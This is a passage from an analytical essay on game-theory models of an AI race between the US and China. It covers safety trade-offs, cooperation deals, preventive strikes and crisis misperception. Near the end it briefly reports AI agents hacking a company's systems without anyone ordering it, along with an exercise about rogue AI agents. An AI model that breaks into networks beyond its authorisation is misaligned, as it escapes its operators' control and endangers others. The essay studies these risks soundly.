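The gap is measured in the same units as safety, so a gap of 1 is the lead a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that would save ten months, a gap of 0.2 is a two-month lead and 0.6 is a six-month lead. With precautions that take ten months, a two-year lead would allow full safety even against a bitter enemy, as Aschenbrenner argues. But if proper precautions would take five years, a two-year lead is a gap of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster with an enmity of 1 is still 60%.

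In this model the follower never builds anything. The leader causes the disaster by cutting its own safety to deter the follower from trying to pass it.

The formula gives the most safety that the leader can choose and still win, and the leader chooses that much because, in the model, it understands the danger perfectly. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated could have a wide lead and use none of it for safety. The model also leaves out war, sabotage and theft, and each team's capability is fixed.

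Another assumption is that neither team can commit itself to a level of safety. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2, so the race is worth only 0.2 to it and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader could commit itself to full safety, the follower would win with a safety of just under 0.9. That outcome would be worth half as much to the leader, about 0.45, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 10%, so both teams would be better off. Without a commitment, the leader would see the follower at 0.9, cut its own safety slightly and win. The follower would respond by cutting its own, and the cuts would continue until the leader's safety was down to 0.2.

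### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens if teams know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
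|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The outcome is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team takes risks if the runner-up is close. Which of these last two cases is safer depends on the model's parameter values, and public knowledge is safer in the third row of the table.

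This is a problem for Kreps's proposal that rival governments share test results, because the results might show two near-equals how close they are. But the model leaves out any useful purpose for information, and real governments could also use it to check that a rival was keeping an agreement.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and always does if capabilities are public or if no team knows any of them, including its own. The exception, which Ding cites against Anthropic, arises when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas show that five teams are safer than two only when µ, the importance of skill, is above about 3.8. By then the chance of disaster is only about 5%, so there is little danger left to reduce.

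### A follower that gambles from behind

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) worry more about what the follower does. In their model, two states move up through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it can deploy safely and win. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

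The follower's best technology is also the technology it understands least. In one example, each deployment of it carries an 11% risk of disaster. If the follower caught up with the leader, it could get the same performance at a 1% risk, because it would then be using technology one step below its best.

A simplified calculation shows when such a follower will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose the race if it waits, and losing reduces its payoff by e, its enmity. Let w be the chance that a single attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster. The attempt reduces the follower's payoff by an average of 0.11 through disaster, plus (1 − w)e because it may fail and lose anyway. Gambling is better than waiting if e × w is greater than 0.11. If w is 14%, a follower with an enmity of 0.9 gambles (0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126), and one with an enmity of 0.6 waits (0.6 × 0.14 = 0.084).

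The same product determines the outcome in the full model. If it is high, meaning that enmity is high and the follower's technology works fairly well, an unequal race is more dangerous than a tie, because the follower takes more risk while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. If the product is moderate, a tie is more dangerous, because the follower starts deploying only once it has caught up. If the product is very low (0.02 or less in the example), both states wait until the technology is safe.

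Stafford and colleagues expect the risk to be lowest, in many cases, when the follower is too far behind to have a real chance. It increases as the follower becomes capable enough to gamble, and may fall again when the two are level. This supports a very wide lead, but a policy that pushes a near-peer back only moderately could make it more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points the same way, though its support is modest because people in an experiment have much less to lose than governments do.

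The leader may become less careful too. If it expects the follower to deploy something dangerous, it can deploy early to end the race first. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the motive for a preventive attack, but they don't model an actual attack or theft. In their model, the states always know each other's level of knowledge, and research moves at a fixed speed, so neither can outpace the other by trying harder.

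Safety research can also backfire in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back while it is behind, and above 20% both can be more cautious. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would start using technology they had been avoiding. Reducing enmity doesn't have this drawback, because more enmity never makes the race safer in the model. For that reason, Stafford and colleagues warn other countries against assuming that widening or narrowing the gap is the best remedy.

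### Whether to race at all

Governments might also agree not to race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two identical countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

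Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. Each then expects 50, but would expect 60 if both were careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the same picture to advocates of racing, and object that it understates how much racing would harm even the winner.

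If c is 30, the game is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's. It is stable for both countries to develop carefully, but it is also stable for both to accelerate, which gives each of them 30. A country that slowed down alone would still face the danger its rival was creating and would be more likely to lose.

In a longer version of the model, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably many rounds away. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would, but at a 50% chance it needs to earn 10 more. Companies usually make money sooner by releasing products faster, so careful development may well earn less. Cooperation would then depend on the threat that a rival would retaliate by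 accelerating permanently.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic because he assumes that the race has already begun. Each country expects the other to deploy if it doesn't, and would suffer from a disaster whoever caused it. It therefore expects the same harm from a disaster whether it deploys or waits, so even the risk of a terrible disaster doesn't make it wait. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

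The RAND model contains the same reasoning. Once the rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating is its best reply. Tan's result therefore depends on one country's restraint making no difference to the danger. If two hasty projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one, or if a country slows down when it sees its rival slow down, the cost no longer cancels out.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) contains a related result for AI that stays dangerous even after developers stop improving it. A severe but constant risk can't stop the race, because developers who already face it have little future left to protect. They have a reason to stop only if the risk grows as AI advances.

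These three models barely address the gap between rivals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes one. In its model, a state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or "pause", which means developing with full precautions and can still lead to a win. C is the loss from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race. It compares two equal states with a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

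| Cost of catastrophe C | Equal states | Leader well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

When C is 3, the leader pauses but the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6% (15% of 38%), compared with 15% if two equal states race and zero if both pause. So a gap is safer than a close race between states that distrust each other, but more dangerous than a close race between states that coordinate. With a somewhat higher C, a gap is clearly better, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does and racing is no longer worthwhile for the follower.

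In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when one state wins. In reality, the loser might still build an unsafe AI, so a careful winner would have to prevent this or defend itself.

### A leader that waits for its rival

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two AI firms in which the leader sometimes lets its rival catch up on purpose. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, while AI can advance at any speed up to 1, which is faster than g. There is no risk as long as the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

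In the simplest case, the risk is constant at any speed above the safe limit. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe speed, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk is smaller than this, two firms in level positions cannot sustain restraint. If its rival races anyway, a firm adds (1 − g)α to its own profit growth by racing too. When the risk is larger than this, the firm prefers to slow down even alone. When the risk is between these two values, each firm does what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the values are 0.5 and 1.

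In the cooperative outcome, the follower never slows down while it is behind. The leader holds its AI at the safe limit until the follower catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research does. This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the leader stays ahead while it is careful.

The leader waits only if it expects the follower to slow down on arrival. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down gets 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing, a tiny difference but enough to make it race. The leader also races if safety research is too far behind, because waiting would take too long.

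Cooperation requires each side to see what the other is doing. If new models stay secret for a while before release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. American companies use some models internally before releasing them, and military projects could stay secret for much longer.

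*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much time a country would have to respond. Gan imagines a leader that halts its development while a follower six months behind keeps going. In his illustrative numbers, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. It slows as it closes the gap because it has less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

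Gan finds that, in these conditions, some domestic safety rules that slow only the leader make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole. These rules slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up. The follower then has very capable AI but knows less about how to control it.

During an agreed pause, both countries' computing power keeps growing, so either could advance faster if it cheated. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. With less time to respond, each country needs more inspections to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the cost of inspections exceeds what the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months. A follower with equal computing power would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring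 from the start.

Closeness therefore helps restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can hold back together once they are level, but hinders it in Gan's, where there is less time to catch a closer rival cheating. The results are compatible because Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other's progress immediately, while Gan's countries must spend resources to see it. Gan's figures are much less certain than their decimals suggest, since they come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

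### Paying the follower not to compete

A leader might instead offer the follower something in return for dropping out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a deal in which the follower stops its own research and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

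Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one will. Every discovery brings some benefit, but research can cause accidents that hurt both countries. The deal saves the follower money, reduces accidents and guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first.

When ordinary AI discoveries are not very valuable, a follower that is far enough behind either drops out on its own or accepts the deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and advocates of a wide lead hope for it. When ordinary discoveries are more valuable, the follower keeps researching however far behind it is. A deal may then be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one example, the two countries cooperate when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would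 rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share anything.

Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. In the same example, the follower loses 4 in every period after the leader reaches transformative AI. If it lost only 1, the two would not reach a deal at any gap, because the leader would have too little reason to fear a race.

Sharing knowledge often works better than paying cash when the leader wants the follower to stop racing. While the leader pays, the gap keeps growing, until the follower is too far behind to compete and the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal at the outset, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader keeps a reason to honour the deal.

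Stafford and Trager see a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the precedent Aschenbrenner cites. The superpowers' first drafts did not offer civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers added the offer because countries without the bomb insisted on it, including several that American intelligence thought could build one within a decade. The leaders made this concession partly because some followers were close behind.

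An AI leader may have less to offer a follower than Stafford and Trager assume. If Chinese companies can already obtain much of the capabilities of American models through distillation, they have little reason to give up their own research in exchange for them. Stafford and Trager show that a deal can sometimes survive even if the follower might be researching in secret, but they don't consider a follower that can take what the leader is offering. In their model, the follower can only race or accept the deal. If the follower is a nuclear-armed state that could also sabotage the leader's data centres, the leader would have to offer it a better deal.

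## Whether either side would attack, and how a crisis could start by mistake

In most formal models of the race, the two countries may build dangerous AI, but they never attack each other. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the AI race would lead to war only if it gave some government a motive to use force and that government then decided force was worth the risk. Most discussion of AI and war is about the motive, but Mueller concentrates on the decision because hostility between governments has always been common and has seldom led to war.

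### When a government might strike

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines what would lead a government to attack a rival's AI programme. It considers four variables: the shift in power the government expects, how well force would prevent that shift, what the government would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

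Fearon's and Powell's models already include the shift in power and the cost of fighting. Adding the effectiveness of the attack is useful because a war settles the dispute in a simple bargaining model, whereas an attack on a few data centres might only postpone it. The attacker would then face an angry rival that was still growing stronger.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the army, as Ding expects, a government that is behind can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI* (issue 430) that advisers who persuade leaders that AI will be immensely powerful help them prepare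 for it, but may also make them more willing to attack. Anthropic's warnings about 2028 could have the same effect.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same ranking for preventive attacks.

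### Why the leader might attack

Under MAIM, the follower is the likely attacker and strikes before the leader finishes. Burdette and Demelash's ranking points to a later moment, when one country has AGI and the other is about to get it, so the leader is the one whose position is about to get worse.

The earlier bargaining example, with 10 points at stake today and 90 later, also shows why the leader might attack. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a war today but only a 50% chance once the follower has AGI too, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. Fighting now is worth 70 points to the leader. Once the two are level, the follower could get 35 of the later points by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to leave the leader more than 55. Adding all 10 of today's points makes peace worth at most 65 to the leader, which is less than 70, so it attacks. If the leader's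 chance of winning fell only to 60%, peace could be worth 74 and a bargain would be possible.

This explains why a leader might attack, but not why it would be *more* likely to attack than the follower. One plausible reason is that a leader with AGI has already seen what the technology can do, while a follower trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone builds it. The leader might also expect its AI to make the attack more effective and the retaliation less damaging. But if its lead were growing by itself, as believers in AI dominance expect, it would have no decline to prevent.

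A close rival gives the leader a more urgent motive to attack but less time to do so, because the leader's monopoly lasts only until the rival catches up. A leader three months ahead would have three months to recognise its advantage, decide that it was worth a war, and prepare to attack. A leader three years ahead would have plenty of time and no need to hurry.

The follower's motive for attacking is also less certain than proponents of MAIM assume. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to be better at using it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. In that case, spying would help China and an attack would be counterproductive.

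### Attacks that governments considered

Germany in 1914 is the standard example of a state that fought because it thought its chances were getting worse. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, draws on this case for his general theory that dominant but declining states start major wars. Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered, with some emphasising German ambitions for expansion and others blaming several governments. Still, Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe in 1914, so it resembles a worried leader more than a desperate follower.

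In 1941, Japan's leaders attacked the much richer United States because an oil embargo had made peace look worse to them than a war they would probably lose. Mueller says Chinese leaders could plausibly feel much the same way if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

The American atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical parallel to a country that has AGI and sees its rival catching up. During it, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950, when the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but had very few, the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Its main planning paper that year, NSC-68, had already rejected preventive war, partly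 because it would be morally repugnant and partly because atomic bombing would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Europe.

The monopoly brought little leverage either. Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the United States had the bomb. American intelligence also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. A country leading in AI that planned to strike before its rival caught up could likewise be too late.

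This is the only time a state has held a monopoly on a weapon this important while its main rival built one, and that state did not attack. But it is only one case, and a country with a more effective weapon might have decided differently.

The United States later considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had argued that a strike would delay the programme by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. The Americans also misunderstood the programme, expecting a plutonium bomb when the one China tested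 that October used enriched uranium.

Five years later the Soviet Union seemed to be considering an attack as well. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Americans did not encourage the idea, and Moscow and Beijing began talks. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was serious or just wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

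The attacks that governments did carry out were against weaker countries:

| Programme | Who considered an attack | What the target could do in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–50 | United States | Overrun much of Europe | Rejected |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Fight a long land war in Asia | Rejected |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Fight a long border war, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons | Not carried out |
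| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Very little | Attacked |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Shell Seoul | Rejected |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Fire missiles, at great risk to itself | Attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Fire missiles and attack nearby bases | Attacked |

Israel and the United States attacked when they thought they could bear the response, and governments held back when they expected a major war. The targets also differed. Iraq and Syria each had one reactor on which the programme depended, while the Americans in the 1940s could not find most of what they would have needed to destroy. Even successful strikes often only delayed a programme. After the 1981 strike, Iraq secretly started a larger one. Fighting with Iran resumed in 2026, less than a year after American and Israeli aircraft had bombed its main nuclear sites.

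Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), test the pattern statistically, using the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. An American president could say all three of China, though the two armies have not fought since the Korean War. The most important difference is that the study covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them.

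An open American or Chinese bombing campaign therefore looks much more like the cases that governments rejected. Covert or limited attacks are harder to rule out. Israel did not admit to bombing the Syrian reactor until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to respond. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed some of the bombers that can carry Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia did not reply with a nuclear attack. (The two countries were already at war, so the attack did not start one.)

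Mueller explains why small attacks are hard to deter. If a government has little to lose by attacking, it may try even if the attack will probably fail. The victim might not be able to prove who was responsible. Threatening the attacker's own AI projects may not deter it, because a state that is losing the race could be glad to have both countries' projects damaged. But he notes that the attacks that are easiest to hide will probably do less damage.

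### What studies of parity and war can show

Organski's claim that rough equality is dangerous has been tested statistically more than most ideas about war. He and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about 20 years, compared the national products of each pair of leading powers, and recorded whether the pair fought a major war.

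| Relation between the two powers | Pairs that fought | Pairs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 0 | 6 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

If war were unrelated to overtaking and the 20 cases were independent, all five wars would fall in the last row by chance about 1.6% of the time. But the cases are not independent, because the two world wars account for most of the pairs that fought, so the evidence is considerably weaker than that figure suggests.

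Stuart Bremer used a much larger sample in *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), covering every pair of states in each year from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 cases. He studied which conditions made a war more likely to begin. War was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Being neighbours had a larger effect, making war more likely. Many pairs in such a sample are unequal and have nothing to fight about, such as a great power and a small country on another continent. Bremer controlled for distance and several other differences between pairs, but it is hard to control for every difference.

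The two studies support Organski over Waltz on whether preponderance is peaceful. Organski and Kugler's middle row, where equal powers that stayed equal did not fight, is just as relevant to AI and fits Fearon's and Powell's models. But the row has only six cases, and neither study offers much evidence about two states that can destroy each other. No pair of nuclear powers has fought a major war, although the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan have fought several times on a limited scale. Both studies also measure power by things like production, population and armed forces, which change over years, and nobody has comparable data for a shift that takes months.

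### Forecasts, plans and games

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant and higher than he used to think. His main reason is the commitment problem. He thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of then gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

A reader who had spent some time on the same question replied that the chance was under 10%, because reliably destroying a rival's nuclear forces is so difficult. Another expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew slowly, as those of ordinary computers did. The difference between the two estimates could decide whether a government attacks. Suppose the follower would lose 100 if it were dominated, and an average of 30 if it attacked to prevent that.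 At a 50% chance of domination, waiting has an expected loss of 50, so attacking is the better choice, but at 10% the expected loss from waiting falls to 10, and waiting is better. Fearon's arguments about submarines and decoys make the lower figure more believable, but a government would act on its own estimate.

Delaney's remedies are openness about AI capabilities and ways for the side that is ahead to bind itself. He admits that openness could backfire if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that political leaders may refuse to give up any national autonomy, even for necessary cooperation, out of conviction or fear of looking unpatriotic.

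Some American analysts want the government to plan for the use of force. Stokes's 2026 report for CNAS recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. At an online event shortly afterwards, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. These could include strikes on Chinese data centres before China had AGI, though he also wants officials to consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres because of what they might do in future would be extremely reckless.

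The United States is ahead in AI, but Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough that would put it behind. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack in response to such a breakthrough less likely. Stokes's proposal is weak evidence that an attack will happen, because military staffs plan for many wars they never fight. An exercise might persuade officials that a strike would not work. It could also encourage China to disperse or conceal its data centres, which would leave American intelligence less certain about Chinese progress.

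Strategy games give another kind of evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes one in which teams typically play governments and technology companies. Teams playing governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said they had become more concerned about this over time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during an AI crisis. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

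The games can't show how often real governments would attack, because players don't live with the consequences of a war they start and the organisers decide how powerful the AI will be. Their results do match Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about the technology drive the decision. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a related result with a game-theory model, in which the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the race less stable, while shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can give both states a reason to cooperate.

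Mueller (2025), in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing they don't know. In the 1960s, doubt about how much a Chinese bomb would matter helped persuade the Americans to wait.

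### When a mistake makes an attack look reasonable

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Somebody still has to order an attack, however confused a crisis becomes. But a government might order one because it has misunderstood what is happening, and AI could make such misunderstandings more common.

Either government could misjudge the other because it can't see all of the other side's AI capabilities. Delaney expects this problem to get worse as companies keep their best models for internal use longer before releasing them. He thinks spies could help, since a government with good sources inside its rival's leading laboratory would know roughly what the AI there could do. If those sources were caught during a crisis, the government would have to guess at its rival's capabilities when it most needed to know them.

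Cyber intrusions are hard to interpret because the same access can serve for spying or for an attack. Suppose American officials find Chinese software inside a network that carries missile warnings. They estimate a 90% chance of finding it if China were about to attack and a 30% chance otherwise, because China spies on such networks anyway. If they had put the chance of an imminent attack at 2%, the discovery should raise it to about 6%. If they had put it at 20% because of a severe crisis, the discovery should raise it to about 43%. Spying that both governments tolerate in quiet times could therefore look like preparation for war during a crisis, even if the spying itself had not changed.

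Officials may also not know who is responsible for a cyberattack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. AI agents could also break into a network without anyone having decided that they should. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If an American laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might not believe that nobody had ordered it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency" describes an exercise in which officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because it would shape how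 other countries responded.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a simulation of Chinese cyber strategy, the attacker disrupted American ports to slow the movement of troops and supplies. When the American team protected the main transport hubs, the attacker turned to commercial services that the team had left exposed. Even three days of disruption could occupy leaders as they tried to decide whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or beginning an attack. This confusion would gain China time, but China would risk Washington assuming that an attack had begun.

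Failing to notice an intrusion can be just as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. The government would think it was strong, the rival would think the government was weak, and both could expect to win. This is Fearon's problem of private information, made worse because one side is wrong about its own forces.

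### Handing decisions to machines

Military AI could also leave people less time to discover such mistakes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a widespread fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to one another faster than anyone can intervene. The term recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading worsened a steep fall in American share prices, which mostly recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but no equivalent institution can pause two armies in a crisis. *Algorithmic Stability* also mentions the concern that defence planners will rely on recommendations from AI systems whose reasoning they can't inspect.

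Nuclear weapons are the most serious case. Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would do the same, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They think automating launch decisions may appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind, because they most fear a disarming strike. The danger from automation would therefore increase if one country pulled far ahead in AI, even if that country kept people in control of its own launches.

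People make mistakes too, and an AI might sometimes be calmer than a frightened official. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A good AI system might have drawn the same conclusion. But nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train it on, and its designers would have had to anticipate that the sensors could be wrong. The political scientist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, suggests that an AI programmed to assume a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

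AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fears of a machine launching missiles are exaggerated for the near future. That seems right as long as governments keep people in charge of launches. Most of the risk probably comes earlier, from AI that sorts intelligence reports, estimates the enemy's next move or shortens the time an officer has to make a recommendation. A president could make the final decision and still depend on an assessment that nobody had been able to check.

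### A crisis over Taiwan

A war between the United States and China is at least as likely to begin over Taiwan as over AI. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the ones American companies use to train their models. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would therefore make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

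American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips from China, so a blockade of Taiwan would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that feared being left behind might see this as an advantage. But a blockade would be a slow way to stop an American project, because existing data centres would keep running and American companies would mostly lose the new chips they had hoped to add. In the game that Axios describes, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the players less stable.

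AI makes Taiwan more valuable to the United States and may make Americans more willing to fight for it. That willingness could deter China if Chinese leaders believe in it. But AI also raises what each government thinks it would lose by backing down, and leaves less room for the compromises that have kept the peace in the Taiwan Strait. New chip factories in the United States would reduce American dependence on the island, but they take years to build and can't yet replace Taiwan's.

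Once fighting had begun, AI projects could become targets even if neither government had gone to war over AI. Mueller expects that either side might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or to weaken its economy and army. Iran set a smaller precedent in March 2026, when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A Chinese or American strike of this kind would be much harder to interpret, because the country under attack would have to judge whether its enemy was trying to win the war over Taiwan or to take a permanent lead in AI.

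## How far China is behind, and whether it is racing

How much each government fears the other's AI depends on how large it thinks the gap is and what it thinks the other is trying to build. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones, so China is a near-peer in models. It is much further behind in computing power, perhaps two years. The Chinese government seems less interested in superintelligence than many Americans assume, although several Chinese companies want to build AGI.

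### Months behind in models

Researchers usually estimate the lag by taking the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding how long ago an American model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many *benchmarks*, or standard tests for AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses nine benchmarks it chose itself, two of which are not public.

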